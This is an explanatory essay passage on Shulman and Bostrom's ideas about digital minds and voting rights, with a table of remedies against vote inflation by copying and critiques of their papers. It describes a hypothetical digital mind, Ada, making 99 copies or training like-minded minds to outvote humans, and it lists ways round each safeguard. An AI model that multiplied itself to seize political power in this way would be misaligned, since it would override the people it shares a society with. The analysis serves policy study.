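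Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could reproduce as quickly and exactly as digital minds. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births, since no welfare system could support all the children. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most duplicates. Applying similar rules to digital minds would then not be unfair discrimination.

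### One voter and 99 copies

Suppose an electorate has 100 voters, including a digital mind named Ada whose interests count as much as anyone's. Ada and 39 others support a new rule, and 60 voters oppose it. Ada then makes 99 copies of herself, who all support it too. With one vote per mind, the rule now passes by 139 votes to 60.

| Remedy | Votes for and against | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
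| Each voter may make one copy | 41 to 60 | All 40 supporters make a copy and win 80 to 60 |
| Copies share the original's vote | 40 to 60 | Create new minds that aren't copies |
| Copies wait 18 years for a vote | 40 to 60 now, 139 to 60 later | Start early |
| Only voters registered before the copying may vote | 40 to 60 | Make the copies before registration closes |

Limiting copies stops Ada from winning alone, but not a group that uses its quota more fully than its opponents do. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first put up enough money to meet its needs. This would protect the welfare system, but a rich voter could afford the copies. If the amount were $10,000 each, Ada would have to put up $210,000 for the 21 copies she needs to win.

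*Dividing the vote* works however many copies Ada makes, because each of the hundred Adas has a hundredth of a vote. The copies can still disagree. If 30 of them change their minds, support falls from 40 votes to 39.7. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies could share rights and responsibilities as a group, because we hold people responsible for what they did years ago, and recent copies may be more alike than a person and their younger self.

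Splitting one vote among the hundred Adas makes sense just after the copying, but twenty years later they may have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each will still have a hundredth of the vote that everyone else has. Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. They would allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to make them. But these limits would penalize the copies for a choice that only the original made.

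Ada could also avoid the rule by training 99 new minds with her politics but none of her memories. A rule that prevented this would have to make her share her vote with any mind she creates. No electorate demands this of parents, but parents need many years to raise a voter, and the child may well disagree with them.

*Waiting periods* treat copies more like children, but they only delay the problem unless it is expensive to keep the copies running. It is also unclear whether to measure the wait in calendar time or in the time the mind experiences. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. A mind that ran a thousand times faster could gain 18 years of experience in less than a week. If it had to wait 18 calendar years, it would have 18,000 years of experience before its first vote.

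*Fixing the votes before copying* is a good rule for a single ballot if registration closes before anyone knows the ballot's subject. As a permanent rule, it would exclude every mind created later, however long it lived and however different it became.

A combination would probably work best. Recent copies could share one vote, and copies that had lived separate lives for a long time could gradually receive their own. If new votes could expand the electorate by at most 1% a year, Ada's side would need about twenty years to gain the 21 votes it lacks, even if every new vote went to one of her copies. The other voters would at least have time to see the change coming and respond.

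### Published criticism

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways digital minds could outweigh human beings. Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as a single being that gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a person does. But their first reason for expecting such beings is that digital minds can multiply quickly, which shows only that a large group of them could outweigh us together. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the voting problem, because Ada wins by having 99 copies, even if each copy's interests count the same as a person's.

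*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that the later paper is too conservative and too inclined to picture AI systems as people. According to the post, the paper tries to adapt something like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the Declaration's basic categories will no longer apply. This problem is more serious for voting, because sharing a vote among copies requires someone to count them. The eighteen Claudes in Arbel and colleagues' story show how hard it already is to tell where one agent ends and another begins. If digital minds could merge, or copy only some of their memories, "one mind" might be no better a voting unit than "one agent".

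In a reply to the post, someone who worked on the paper calls it "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". Bostrom and Shulman write that they aren't ready to endorse its claims with confidence. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that free copying conflicts with equal votes, so that point doesn't depend on their authority. But their suggestions for resolving the conflict are only an outline.

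Another of Shulman and Bostrom's suggestions could make the problem worse. To protect humans who are greatly outnumbered, they consider creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve people's rights. They ask whether it would be wrong to design a mind to consent to such an arrangement. Giving these minds the vote would raise a further difficulty, because whoever designed them would have chosen the views of most of the electorate. Even for a good cause, this would be the kind of mass production that the limits on copying are supposed to prevent.

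Bostrom and Shulman think it isn't obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree. They suggest storing copies of early systems, so that society can restrict them for safety now and compensate them later if they are owed something. This would work better for money than for votes, since nobody can rerun all the ballots that an agent missed. Even so, the five companies shouldn't give their 24 agents votes of their own on such uncertain grounds, because company A would immediately have 20 of those votes.
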